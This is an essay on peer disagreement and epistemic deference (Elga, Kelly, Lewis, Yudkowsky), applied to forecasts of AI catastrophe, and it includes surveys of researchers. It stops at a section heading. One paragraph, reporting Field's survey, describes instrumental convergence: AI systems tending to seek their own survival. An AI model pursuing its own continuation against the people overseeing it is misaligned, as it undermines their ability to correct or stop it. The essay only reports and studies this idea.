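# Epistemic modesty, peer disagreement and deference in debates about AI risk and timelines

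## What philosophers say about disagreement between equals

The epistemology of disagreement studies how people should respond when others with the same information and similar ability reach a different conclusion. Philosophers fall into two broad camps. Conciliationists hold that you should become substantially less confident when you learn of such a disagreement. Defenders of steadfast views hold that you may sometimes keep your opinion, or most of it. Juries and weather forecasters face this problem, and so do people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI), where well-informed participants differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and when human-level AI will arrive.

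Two imaginary researchers, Nadia and Oscar, have read the same papers and discussed the same arguments. Nadia's credence in an AI catastrophe, meaning the probability she gives it, is 40%, while Oscar's is 2%. They regard each other as epistemic peers, meaning that before considering this question, each would have said the other was equally likely to get it right. An epistemic superior would be more likely to get it right. If Nadia moved towards 2% because Oscar believes it, she would be deferring to him, wholly or in part.

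Oscar's figure is evidence about how well Nadia has judged what she read, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. It adds no fact about AI, since she has already read what he has read. Higher-order evidence can also come from sources other than disagreement. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin retells a standard example in which a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then learns that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Hypoxic pilots get such sums right only half the time. She has the same gauge readings as before but less reason to trust her arithmetic.

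The simplest conciliatory response for Nadia and Oscar is to split the difference, which puts both at 21%.

### The equal weight view

The philosopher Elga (2006) proposed the equal weight view, an influential form of conciliationism, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, when an advisor disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal your prior conditional probability that you would be right. "Prior" means setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question and whatever you know of the advisor's reasoning. "Conditional" means given what you have learned about the circumstances, for example that one of you was short of sleep. If you count the advisor as a peer and the circumstances favour neither of you, the probability is 50%.

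Elga's main argument starts from a horse race:

1. You and a friend judge races by eye. Beforehand, you think that whenever the two of you disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken.
2. You see Horse A win. Your friend sees Horse B win.
3. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you are right. You would then have some evidence that you are the better judge, obtained merely by disagreeing with her.
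4. Now repeat this over a long series of races, with nobody ever telling you the results. If you may claim 70% each time, you should expect to have been right in 70% of the disputes. Treating the disputes as independent, 20 of them would give you a 95% chance of having won more than half, and 100 would make it practically certain.
5. You would thus become extremely confident that you are the better judge just by counting disagreements. That is absurd, so 70% was too high, and so is any other figure above 50%.

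Philosophers call this kind of illegitimate self-certification bootstrapping. Elga compares it to checking your colour vision by looking at many walls and noting that each has the colour it appears to have. Even if you had in fact called far more races correctly than your friend, comparing your verdicts with theirs would give you no evidence of it. Likewise, Nadia cannot treat a long run of unresolved arguments with Oscar about AI as a record of his errors.

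Under the equal weight view, your confidence in your answer should match how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before working it out, in a disagreement of this kind. The view is often mistaken for a rule of averaging. Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a modest dinner, and you get $28 while she gets $280. The average is $154, which nobody should believe. Elga argues that the circumstances of this disagreement include your finding her answer insane. Before doing the sum, you would have said that you were much more likely to be right in such a case, so you may keep your $28. If she finds your answer equally insane, the symmetry returns. If past disagreements of that sort ended with each of you admitting error about half the time, you should again be 50% confident that you are right.

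Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds this last verdict deeply implausible. In the version Bogardus discusses, the friend says one share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can see that this is wrong, and however good your friend's track record is, it should not change your mind. That may be right about the restaurant case, but it gives little help to Nadia or Oscar, because neither 2% nor 40% exceeds any known total. If each finds the other's figure preposterous, that favours neither of them.

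Elga gives a more general version for credences. Nadia should ask what probability of catastrophe she would have accepted before thinking the matter through, given that she would arrive at 40% and Oscar at 2%. The answer could be 21%. It would be lower if she had independent reason to think that people who study dramatic risks, including her and Oscar, tend to settle on estimates that are too high.

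### Judging the other person independently

All this depends on rating Oscar's reliability without assuming that he is wrong about AI. The philosopher David Christensen turned that condition into a principle, usually called independence. Bogardus quotes his 2007 wording, which says that explanations of a disagreement should be assessed in a way "independent of my reasoning on the matter under dispute". Under this principle, Nadia can rate Oscar as a worse judge of AI for skimming the key papers or having a poor record on other forecasts, but not for putting the risk at 2% when she thinks it is plainly about 40%.

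The case for independence is that without it, anyone can dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. In Justin's example, two copy-editors with equally good records check the same article. One finds 76 mistakes and the other finds 70. The first would beg the question if she used her own count as proof that her colleague had missed some.

The main difficulty for independence comes from disagreements in which the disputed evidence is overwhelming. Suppose that a sensible colleague, sober and apparently sincere, says that the Black Death never happened. The natural response is to conclude from the historical evidence that he is wrong, but independence seems to forbid this. Justin reports Christensen's answer that you can explain the colleague's claim without drawing on the evidence about the plague, since perhaps he is joking or has lost a bet. Critics reply that this reaches the right result indirectly,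 when the historical evidence was itself a perfectly good reason. Justin proposes to narrow the principle so that it excludes only the reasons that the disagreement puts in question. If you and your colleague are peers on common historical knowledge, you may still rely on a detailed article about the plague that he has not read. Justin admits that it is not always clear which evidence a disagreement puts in question.

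Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, adds that many less conciliatory accounts face some of the same difficulties. Anyone who thinks that evidence of a fault in your own reasoning should count for something needs a way to weigh it that doesn't rely on that same reasoning. In debates about AI, it is hard to decide how much to set aside. Nadia can set aside her reasoning about catastrophe and still judge Oscar by his views on the pace of AI progress. If she also has to set aside her reasoning about the pace of progress, she may have little left to judge him by.

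### Kelly's appeal to the evidence itself

Thomas Kelly objects that this picture leaves out what the evidence supports. In 2005 he defended what Elga calls the right-reasons view, on which the proper response to a disagreement typically depends on who has evaluated the evidence correctly. If the papers that Nadia and Oscar have read support 2%, Oscar may keep his estimate and Nadia should adopt it. If they support 40%, Oscar should be the one to revise his estimate.

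Kelly later gave up part of this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, first published in 2010, Kelly (2011) describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and knows her proof is sound. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each studies it independently and declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. Her colleagues' verdicts are evidence, even though they are misleading, and if the whole profession's dissent should lower her confidence, one colleague's should lower it a little.

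Kelly still rejects the idea that the peers' verdicts settle everything. In one of his cases, you and I share evidence that makes a hypothesis unlikely. You read it correctly and arrive at a credence of 20%, while I badly overrate it and arrive at 80%. Splitting the difference takes us both to 50%. Kelly agrees that I should come down, and even that you should go up somewhat, but he objects that we each have to move 30 points although you reasoned well and I reasoned badly. In another case the evidence supports 30%, but both peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they compare notes and settle on 80%, the equal weight view implies that this is now the reasonable credence for them and that any lower confidence would be unreasonable. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken credences can make the result rational.

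Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, which says that what you should believe depends on the original evidence and on how you and your peer reacted to it. If the evidence supports 2%, Nadia and Oscar should both end up above 2% but below 21%. If it supports 40%, they should end up between 21% and 40%. Kelly offers no formula for the exact figure and thinks no general answer exists.

Kelly argues that Elga's horse-race argument does not apply to his view, because he never grants you a flat 70% in every dispute. Sometimes the total evidence will favour you and sometimes your friend. He also thinks that a run of disagreements can justify demoting a peer. For example, a fellow student might seem sensible at the first meeting of a seminar but spend the term defending flimsy arguments, so that by the end you no longer rate her as your equal. Elga would require grounds for this that are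 independent of the disputed questions, whereas Kelly thinks it can be enough that her arguments really were flimsy and you saw that they were.

Conciliationists have two replies. The first is that Kelly counts the original evidence twice, because he weighs it alongside two judgments that already reflect it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, considers this the most promising defence of equal weight but rejects it. He argues that if a judgment replaces the evidence it is based on, then the next judgment, based on the first, replaces that one too, and so on until no evidence is left.

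The other reply is that Nadia and Oscar each believe they are the one who read the papers correctly, so if you tell them that the better reader should move less, each will move less. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel identical from the inside, but answers that it still matters which of the two has taken place. He is surely right that it matters to an onlooker who knows the answer, but his view gives the disputants very little guidance.

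Kelly and Elga may differ little in practice here. Kelly allows that higher-order evidence can overwhelm the original evidence when that evidence is thin, and no argument for or against an AI catastrophe is as strong as a proof. He also allows that peer opinion counts for more as the number of peers grows, provided they are independent. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a certain distinction in the theory of meaning, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. If students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. A hundred people who took an estimate of 40%, or 2%, from the same few writers should therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent peers.

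### Tangled disputes and the charge of spinelessness

Critics accuse the equal weight view of spinelessness. They argue that thoughtful people disagree about nearly every interesting question in politics, ethics and philosophy, so a person who weighs all their opinions equally would have no convictions on those questions.

Elga replies that in such disputes people seldom count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning on abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. Beth may be as clever and honest as Ann, but in Elga's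 sense she is not Ann's peer on this question, and Ann need not give her view equal weight. By contrast, you can judge how reliable a friend is at multiplication from her training and record, without any opinion on the calculation in dispute.

Disagreement about AI risk resembles disagreement about abortion in this respect. The gap between 40% and 2% usually reflects other disagreements about how soon machines will do most scientific work, whether developers can make a very capable system reliably do what they intend, whether governments would react in time, and how far anyone should trust abstract argument about unprecedented events. If Nadia thinks Oscar is wrong on most of these, she can treat him as Ann treats Beth.

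The resemblance is incomplete, however. Some of these linked questions are answered within a few years, such as whether a system can do a given task by a given date or whether a legislature passes a law. Nadia and Oscar can therefore build track records that both accept, which Ann and Beth cannot do about souls. Elga also concedes that when two people share most of an outlook and differ only on a few closely connected points, his view requires them to revise their views substantially. Two machine learning researchers who agree on how present systems work but disagree about one or two steps in the argument for catastrophe are in that position.

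The reply allows each camp to dismiss the other to a considerable degree. Suppose Nadia and Oscar each think, based on the linked questions, that their own figure would be the sound one in four out of five disputes like this. If they weight the two figures accordingly, Nadia moves to about 32% and Oscar to about 10%. Both have followed the rule, and they are still more than 20 points apart.

Elga considers the complaint that this policy lets people ignore their opponents. He answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that most people would have to defer far more than they do now. A harder version of the complaint is that Ann should treat all the linked questions as a single dispute and stop judging Beth less reliable because of her answers to them. Elga replies that once Ann sets so much aside, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth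 to be, so the equal weight view does not settle how much weight she should give Beth's opinion.

This means Ann does not have to suspend judgment, but it does not show that she is right. If the equal weight view gives no verdict, it cannot justify Nadia's staying at 40% or Oscar's 2%. The more issues they treat as part of a single disagreement, the less the view can help either of them. Evidence from outside that disagreement would help, such as the results of past forecasts.

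### Disagreement about disagreement

Many epistemologists reject the equal weight view, including some whom its defenders regard as peers, so by their own rule the defenders should doubt it. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, argues from two premises: peers who recognise that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it, and recognised peers do disagree about conciliationism. Dixon concludes that no one has a right to believe conciliationism while the disagreement lasts, but grants that this leaves open whether it is true.

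A related but stronger objection is that the equal weight view is incoherent. Suppose Nadia has moved from 40% to 21% because she accepts equal weight. She then meets philosophers she respects who reject it, and her credence in the view falls to 50%. On the steadfast alternative, she should have stayed at 40%. If she hedges evenly between the two rules, she arrives at 30.5%. But equal weight still prescribes 21%, so applying it to the dispute about equal weight has led her to violate it. Weatherson first made an argument of this kind in 2007, using two baseball fans, one of whom gives an injured player a 70% chance of playing and the other 30%.

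Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, illustrates the same problem with a conciliationist named Connie, who is 99% confident in conciliationism until an equally able colleague rejects it with equal confidence. She drops to 50%. Now less sure of conciliationism, she wonders whether she conceded too much and rises to about 75%. Conciliationism then seems likely again, so she falls to about 62%. In a simplified version, where she starts from complete certainty, the process has a stable point at two thirds. Even there the reasoning is odd, because the more likely Connie thinks her view is, the less it permits her to believe it. Christensen nonetheless concludes that epistemic modesty can be defended.

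In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007), Elga accepts that a conciliatory view is incoherent if it applies to every subject. He retreats to a partly conciliatory view, which calls for giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. The reason for this exemption applies to methods on any subject. A method that ever recommends a rival method over itself gives two incompatible instructions for the same situation and is therefore incoherent. Nadia may then move to 21% on AI without giving ground to critics of the rule she followed.

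Many find this exemption hard to accept. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that neither Elga nor later defenders have justified it. Weatherson thinks that if anyone is entitled to stand firm, it is the person with the easier question. In Weatherson's example, two people know that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, but disagree about whether that makes four pieces or five. Two philosophers then disagree about how the first pair should respond. On Elga's view, the person who says four should give some ground, while the philosopher, who faces intricate arguments on both sides, should give none.

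Recent defenders have tried to defend conciliationism without the exemption. Justin points out that Dixon's argument treats belief as all or nothing. With credences, a conciliationist can average the profession's opinions of conciliationism and may still end up favouring it. If eight peers gave the view 80% and two gave it 10%, the average would be 66%. Justin offers this only to show that the view need not defeat itself, and the example assumes that most peers favour it. In a survey of the debate, Justin describes the response to conciliationism as largely negative, so the real average could well be lower. Dixon expects that peers will dispute the premises of any such defence, and that conciliationists will then have to doubt the defence as well.

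Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, notes that many views about the significance of disagreement face this problem to some degree, not only conciliationism. Kelly's total evidence view is an obvious candidate, since it also gives some weight to the peers who reject it. For Justin, the decisive question is whether higher-order evidence should change our beliefs about the world at all, which philosophers have not settled. If it should, Justin argues, some form of conciliationism probably follows.

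## Lewis's case for deference and Yudkowsky's case against it

Much of the argument for deferring to others goes back to a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The theorem concerns two people with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

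Suppose Nadia's 40% and Oscar's 2% were common knowledge, and consider every situation that their common knowledge leaves open. Nadia's probability must be 40% in all of them, whatever she has privately learned, or Oscar could not be sure of it. Her average across them is therefore 40%, and by the same reasoning Oscar's is 2%. But both averages are the same quantity, the shared prior probability of catastrophe given what is common knowledge, which cannot be both 40% and 2%.

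The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used this result to ask whether lasting disagreements are honest. Econlib (2015) quotes their explanation that another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They acknowledge that Aumann's assumptions are strong, but argue that even under weaker ones, people with the same priors cannot get stuck in a disagreement unless somebody has made a mistake. Nadia and Oscar have read the same papers, so private information explains little of their disagreement. Either their priors differ or at least one of them has misjudged the evidence.

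Under Aumann's theorem, the probability that two people end up agreeing on need not be the average of their initial estimates. Gregory Lewis, whose defence of deference is discussed in the next part, gives a counterexample to averaging in his notes, which he credits to the software developer Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins out of sight, tells you how the first landed and tells another person how the second landed. You must each give the probability that both are heads. Yours is heads, so you say 1/2, and the other person also says 1/2. Anyone who had been told tails would have said 0, so you can now both conclude that the probability is 1, even though the average of your two reports was 1/2.

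### Lewis's strong modesty

Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, published his essay in October 2017. He addressed it to effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to help others, and to rationalists, a related community that tries to reason better. He thought both groups were far too sure of themselves.

Lewis argues that on virtually every question, your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors. Your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's. This extends the equal weight view from a single advisor to everyone with a relevant opinion. As a rule of thumb, Lewis suggests finding the people most likely to be expert on the question and believing them if they agree. If they are divided, he thinks you should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing you find one side.

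Lewis argues from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have argued until each knows everything the other has noticed, and Adam's credence is still 0.8 while Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver has not seen the tree and knows only their credences and that they are equally reliable. His best estimate is 0.6. Over 10,000 such trees, he would make smaller errors by choosing the midpoint than by leaning towards either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also move to 0.6.

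Adam and Beatrice have seen the tree, and Oliver has not. Lewis answers with the double-counting argument that conciliationists use against Kelly. Adam's 0.8 already includes what he made of the leaves, so the fact that they still look like oak leaves to him is no reason to go back up from 0.6. Weatherson's objection applies here too, but Lewis is right over a long run of trees, as long as Adam and Beatrice really are peers.

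Adding more people strengthens the case. If individual guesses scatter around the truth with a typical error of *σ*, the average of *n* independent guesses has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This depends on the guesses being independent, which those of Cohen's Oxford and Harvard philosophers were not. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging a hundred guesses only halves the error, and averaging a million does hardly any better.

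Lewis thinks you should move most or all of the way toward the views of people who know more than you. He compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn almost nothing more about the time from the sundial.

People who dismiss a whole body of experts usually point to a bias or a bad record. Lewis asks how these critics are any better. Economists may forecast badly, but that helps their critics' case only if the critics forecast better. Ideology may distort economists' work, but amateurs have ideologies too, and know less economics. Even experts with a bias that amateurs lack may still be more reliable. A drug company, for example, wants evidence that its product works, but such evidence is easier to get when the product does work. Even if critics show that one group of experts is hopeless, another group may still know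 more than they do.

Lewis is equally suspicious of simple arguments that seem to settle questions that experts disagree on. For example, a beginner in economics learns that a minimum wage must reduce employment, then finds that 38 leading economists were fairly evenly split on whether it would. The economists all know the beginner's argument, so they presumably also know something the beginner does not. Lewis advises anyone who thinks they have a new argument to show it to the experts and see whether it changes their minds.

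He accepts that some people's contrarian views turn out right more often than chance would predict. In his experience, most of these views are still wrong, much as a successful venture capitalist loses money on most investments. This is only his impression, since he gives no count of their predictions.

### Yudkowsky on institutions that miss things

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* came out within weeks of Lewis's essay. Yudkowsky starts from an economist's joke that a $20 bill on the pavement can't be real because somebody would already have picked it up. That reasoning would be sound if the bill had lain for hours in a busy railway station. It also holds for share prices, because thousands of well-paid people look for mistakes in them and profit by correcting any they find.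 Yudkowsky therefore accepts the market's prices over his own opinion.

Most institutions don't work like this. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, summarises the three causes of failure that Yudkowsky describes:

- The people who could correct a mistake gain nothing by doing so.
- Somebody knows the answer, but the people who need it cannot tell that person from the many others clamouring for attention.
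- Several parts of a system are broken at once, so nobody can repair it by acting alone.

Yudkowsky therefore wants people to judge each institution by its incentives. He did this when his wife's severe winter depression did not respond to the standard light box. He found no study of much brighter light and saw no reason to assume that medical researchers had tried it. He spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and she improved greatly. Her case is a single one with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others.

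Yudkowsky's claims for outsiders are more limited than his tone suggests. He thinks a person might improve on civilisation's knowledge up to twice in a lifetime, each time after years of work. About once a year, a person might combine existing unorthodox ideas into something better for their own use. He thinks outsiders can choose a side in a dispute between experts more often than that. He compares this to picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it.

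In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admires this analysis but doubts that incentives explain most failures. In about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracy, the obstacle was one official who could have solved the problem without sacrificing anything and chose not to.

In a comment beneath the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a reader identifies a larger gap. Yudkowsky explains why society might fail to adopt a good idea, but a person with an untried idea needs to know how likely it is to be good given that nobody has adopted it. That also depends on what share of promising ideas are good. Suppose society overlooks half of all good ideas and adopts no bad ones. If one in five promising ideas is good, an untried one has an 11% chance of being good. If one in a hundred is, the chance is about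 0.5%. Society is equally inadequate in both cases, and Yudkowsky gives no way to estimate the share of promising ideas that are good.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is Japanese monetary policy. He had written that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. When a friend asked how a non-economist could know this, Yudkowsky replied that he was relying on economists who wrote blogs, especially Scott Sumner. He argued that nobody could profit from correcting the Bank, because share prices already reflected its policy and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Less than a month after this exchange, in 2013, the Bank set out to double the money supply under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. Yudkowsky wrote that real output, which had been falling, promptly grew by 2.3%.

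In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked this against government data. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. The Bank also did not achieve lasting inflation at its 2% target before 2022. Barnett did not conclude that the Bank had been wrong to create more money. Sumner replied that the policy probably raised output for a time, but that "trillions" seemed excessive.

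In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its own record, which found that a decade of easing had shifted expectations somewhat but had failed to anchor inflation at 2% (Kihara and Yamazaki, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, 2024). According to Kihara, the Bank's research credited the stimulus with raising output by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. In an economy of roughly $5 trillion, that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or somewhat under $1 trillion over a decade. The Bank has an interest in these estimates, and Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation, BOJ study says* (2024) notes that its studies generally favour its past conduct.

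Yudkowsky was probably right about which way Japan's policy should move, but he overstated both the gain and how clearly events had confirmed his view. Japan never tried a much stronger stimulus, which might have done more.

The example is also weaker evidence against Lewis than it first appears. Established economists had been urging Japan towards higher inflation for years. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* recalls that in 1998 Adam Posen proposed a 3% inflation target and Paul Krugman suggested 4%. A follower of Lewis who gave such economists more weight than the Bank's governors could have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion without understanding the argument for it.

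### Conditioning on everything you know

Yudkowsky also objects to modesty as a theory. He says you should estimate your reliability from all the evidence you have about yourself, including your training, your past mistakes and the bets you have won and lost. In his account, modest people use one very general fact, that they think their reasoning is good, and ignore the rest. He accepts Aumann's theorem, but points out that ideal reasoners change their beliefs in response to evidence, including what the others believe, and never for the sake of agreement.

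Yudkowsky does defer when he has evidence that he should. His colleague Anna Salamon once advised him to improvise a lesson on sunk costs instead of writing it out in advance. He heard her reasons but spent two months on a script anyway, and it failed. After that he hesitated to disagree with her. An outsider comparing their reputations at the time would have backed him, so advice to trust the more eminent person would not have helped.

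Rule M is Yudkowsky's name for the principle he believes modest people follow without stating it. The rule applies to everyone who thinks they reason better than average. Some of them trust the Bible, some trust the words of Muhammad, and some trust Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Most believe they are unlike the others. Under Rule M, each must assume that their own error rate is the average for the whole class, without considering which method they use.

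He argues that this way of thinking leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose modest people treat every brain as a receiver that picks up a signal about the truth, and have no reason to think their own is better than average. Since most people believe in God, the modest should too. Yudkowsky put this to an advocate of the view, who answered "just no". But anyone who may say that about God is using their own judgment about when to disagree, which modesty was supposed to rule out. Yudkowsky also considers a superintelligent AI. Until now, everyone who believed themselves vastly more intelligent than any human has been mistaken, and many were psychiatric patients. Under Rule M, the AI should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient too. By the same rule, you should be about 33% confident that you are asleep, since dreamers usually think they are awake.

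Defenders of epistemic modesty often reply that any crackpot could claim to have special evidence. Yudkowsky thinks crackpots can misuse any rule for human reasoning. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) adds that the reminder "being wrong feels just like being right" is as easy to give to someone who is right as to someone who is wrong, so it cannot help anyone tell the two apart. He suspects that people remember it mainly when they already doubt somebody.

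Criticizing Rule M is fair if anyone holds it. Finney came close to holding it, since he took the average opinion of humanity as his default on most issues. Lewis does not hold it, because he weights each person's opinion according to their knowledge, intelligence and known biases.

### Who chooses the experts?

Lewis had already given a credence of about 0.1 that a god exists, after the researcher Carl Shulman challenged him to state his credences in hard cases. He largely discounted the billions of believers, because most people do not arrive at their religion independently. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but he discounted them too, because believers are more likely to enter that field. He gave more weight to the tendency of better-informed people towards atheism. He did not go close to zero, because some excellent thinkers are religious.

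This answers Yudkowsky's first case, but the answer depends on Lewis's decisions about whose opinions to discount. Yudkowsky had suggested that a plain average of the world's opinions might be about 80%, and those decisions account for the entire drop to 10%. A devout person could make different decisions and remain devout. The same problem arises with AI. Nadia might defer to people who have studied catastrophic risk for years, while Oscar suspects that, like philosophers of religion, they chose the subject because they already believed in it.

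Lewis concedes part of this. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it could. Before deferring, you would have had to decide whether the question belonged to explosives or to physics. Lewis admits that such choices come close to judging the question itself and leave room to adjust the result until it suits you. He suggests looking for signs that take less expertise to judge, such as whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or which group a well-informed third party believed. In this case, the American and German governments both acted as if the physicists might be right. Without such signs, he thinks you should accept that you are unlikely to do better than the experts who failed to agree.

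A later critic of Lewis's view sees no justification for letting people use their own judgment to select experts but not to assess those experts' reasoning afterwards. Suppose you pick Geoff and Hilda as equally good guides to whether sleeping pills work, and Geoff then defends his answer with homeopathy. Lewis would have let you exclude homeopaths from the start because they reason poorly about medicine in general. But on a strict reading of his rule, you may not now trust Geoff less for reasoning the same way about sleeping pills. Someone who rejects free trade could abuse the freedom to judge experts' reasoning by dismissing every trade economist, but the critic blames that on the person's bad reasoning. As with Kelly's case of the student with flimsy arguments, the critic's argument is convincing when the error is as plain as homeopathy, but Nadia and Oscar each think the other has made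 an error, and neither can show it.

Alexander raises a similar problem for Yudkowsky, asking how you can know when your own judgment is good enough to overrule an institution's. You would have to trust your judgment about that as well, and so on without end. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that his readers are likely to reason better than average. Alexander thinks this is probably true, but compares it to a book that tells everyone to buy shares and comes in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett.

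Modesty leads to a regress, which Richard Ngo describes in *Epistemic modesty*. If you reason by some method, you should allow for the chance that the method is flawed and become a little less confident. The corrected method might be flawed too, so you correct again, and eventually believe very little. Ngo also finds a tension in the symmetry argument. If disagreeing with one equally able person can lower your confidence from 80% to 50%, the combined opinion of billions should overwhelm your own, and no rational person could defy a consensus. Ngo suggests some possible solutions but does not claim that any of them works. Lewis stops the regress by not applying modesty to itself, as Elga does, and admits that this is inelegant.

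### Where the two sides part

In practice, Lewis and Yudkowsky agree on a lot. Both would tell people not to bet against the stock market, and both think that some people judge better than others. Lewis, like Yudkowsky, wants people to keep developing unpopular ideas, because a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. And Yudkowsky gets most of his unorthodox opinions from experts.

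Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about whether your own view of the arguments may count for more than one vote once you have chosen your experts. Lewis says it may not, while Yudkowsky thinks it may if you have reason to trust yourself on that subject. They also disagree about how often whole professions go wrong in ways that an outsider can detect. Lewis grants that incentives distort expert opinion, but thinks the experts are usually still more likely to be right than an amateur who has noticed the distortion.

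Yudkowsky and Alexander also worry about different mistakes. Yudkowsky worries that able people will give up on good ideas, and says he would take modesty seriously if its advocates accomplished more than other people. Alexander considers this the wrong test, because he thinks the purpose of modesty is to prevent blunders. His father used to leave sales presentations for time-share holiday homes convinced that he had to buy one. The family would remind him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he never bought one. Peter McCluskey, in *Book review*, thinks excess modesty does serious harm in some areas, such as starting a company or writing a novel, but was not persuaded that it is harmful in general. He also notes that Yudkowsky contradicts the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accurate forecasters. Yudkowsky expects the outside view (judging a case by how similar cases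 turned out) to fail in novel situations. Tetlock found that the best forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique, and combine them with the details of the case.

Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky counts how often contrarians beat the experts they opposed and how often they failed to. Such a count would do much to settle the dispute.

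## Whose AI forecasts to trust: researchers, forecasters or past trends

Anyone who wants to follow Lewis's advice on AI has to decide who the experts are. AI researchers know the technology, generalist forecasters have good records on other subjects, and people who work on AI safety have studied the risk itself. These groups' median estimates of the probability of a catastrophe this century range from well under 1% to 25%. Many of the shorter-range forecasts they made between 2022 and 2025 have now resolved, so the groups' accuracy can be compared.

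### What AI researchers expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. According to the group's *FAQ*, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question.

Only 15% of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts reasonably replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure did not come from campaigners. But this also makes it a weaker guide, because people who have barely considered a question are not obviously experts on it. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

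The answers also depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published report of the survey, gives 2047 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated in 2022. The corresponding year for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Wording can shift probabilities even more. In another 2023 survey, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number and gave events such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was one in 15 million.

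Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought that people generally overstate them. Most had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that explaining the ideas better would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the few safety researchers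 among the respondents came from a single fellowship.

People who work on the risk full time give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so we would expect a high median whatever the true risk. Lewis raised the same problem about philosophers of religion. Oscar therefore has a reason to discount the 25%, though that doesn't support 2% as the right figure.

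*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could easily hold that policy preference whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or 25%.

### Superforecasters and specialists

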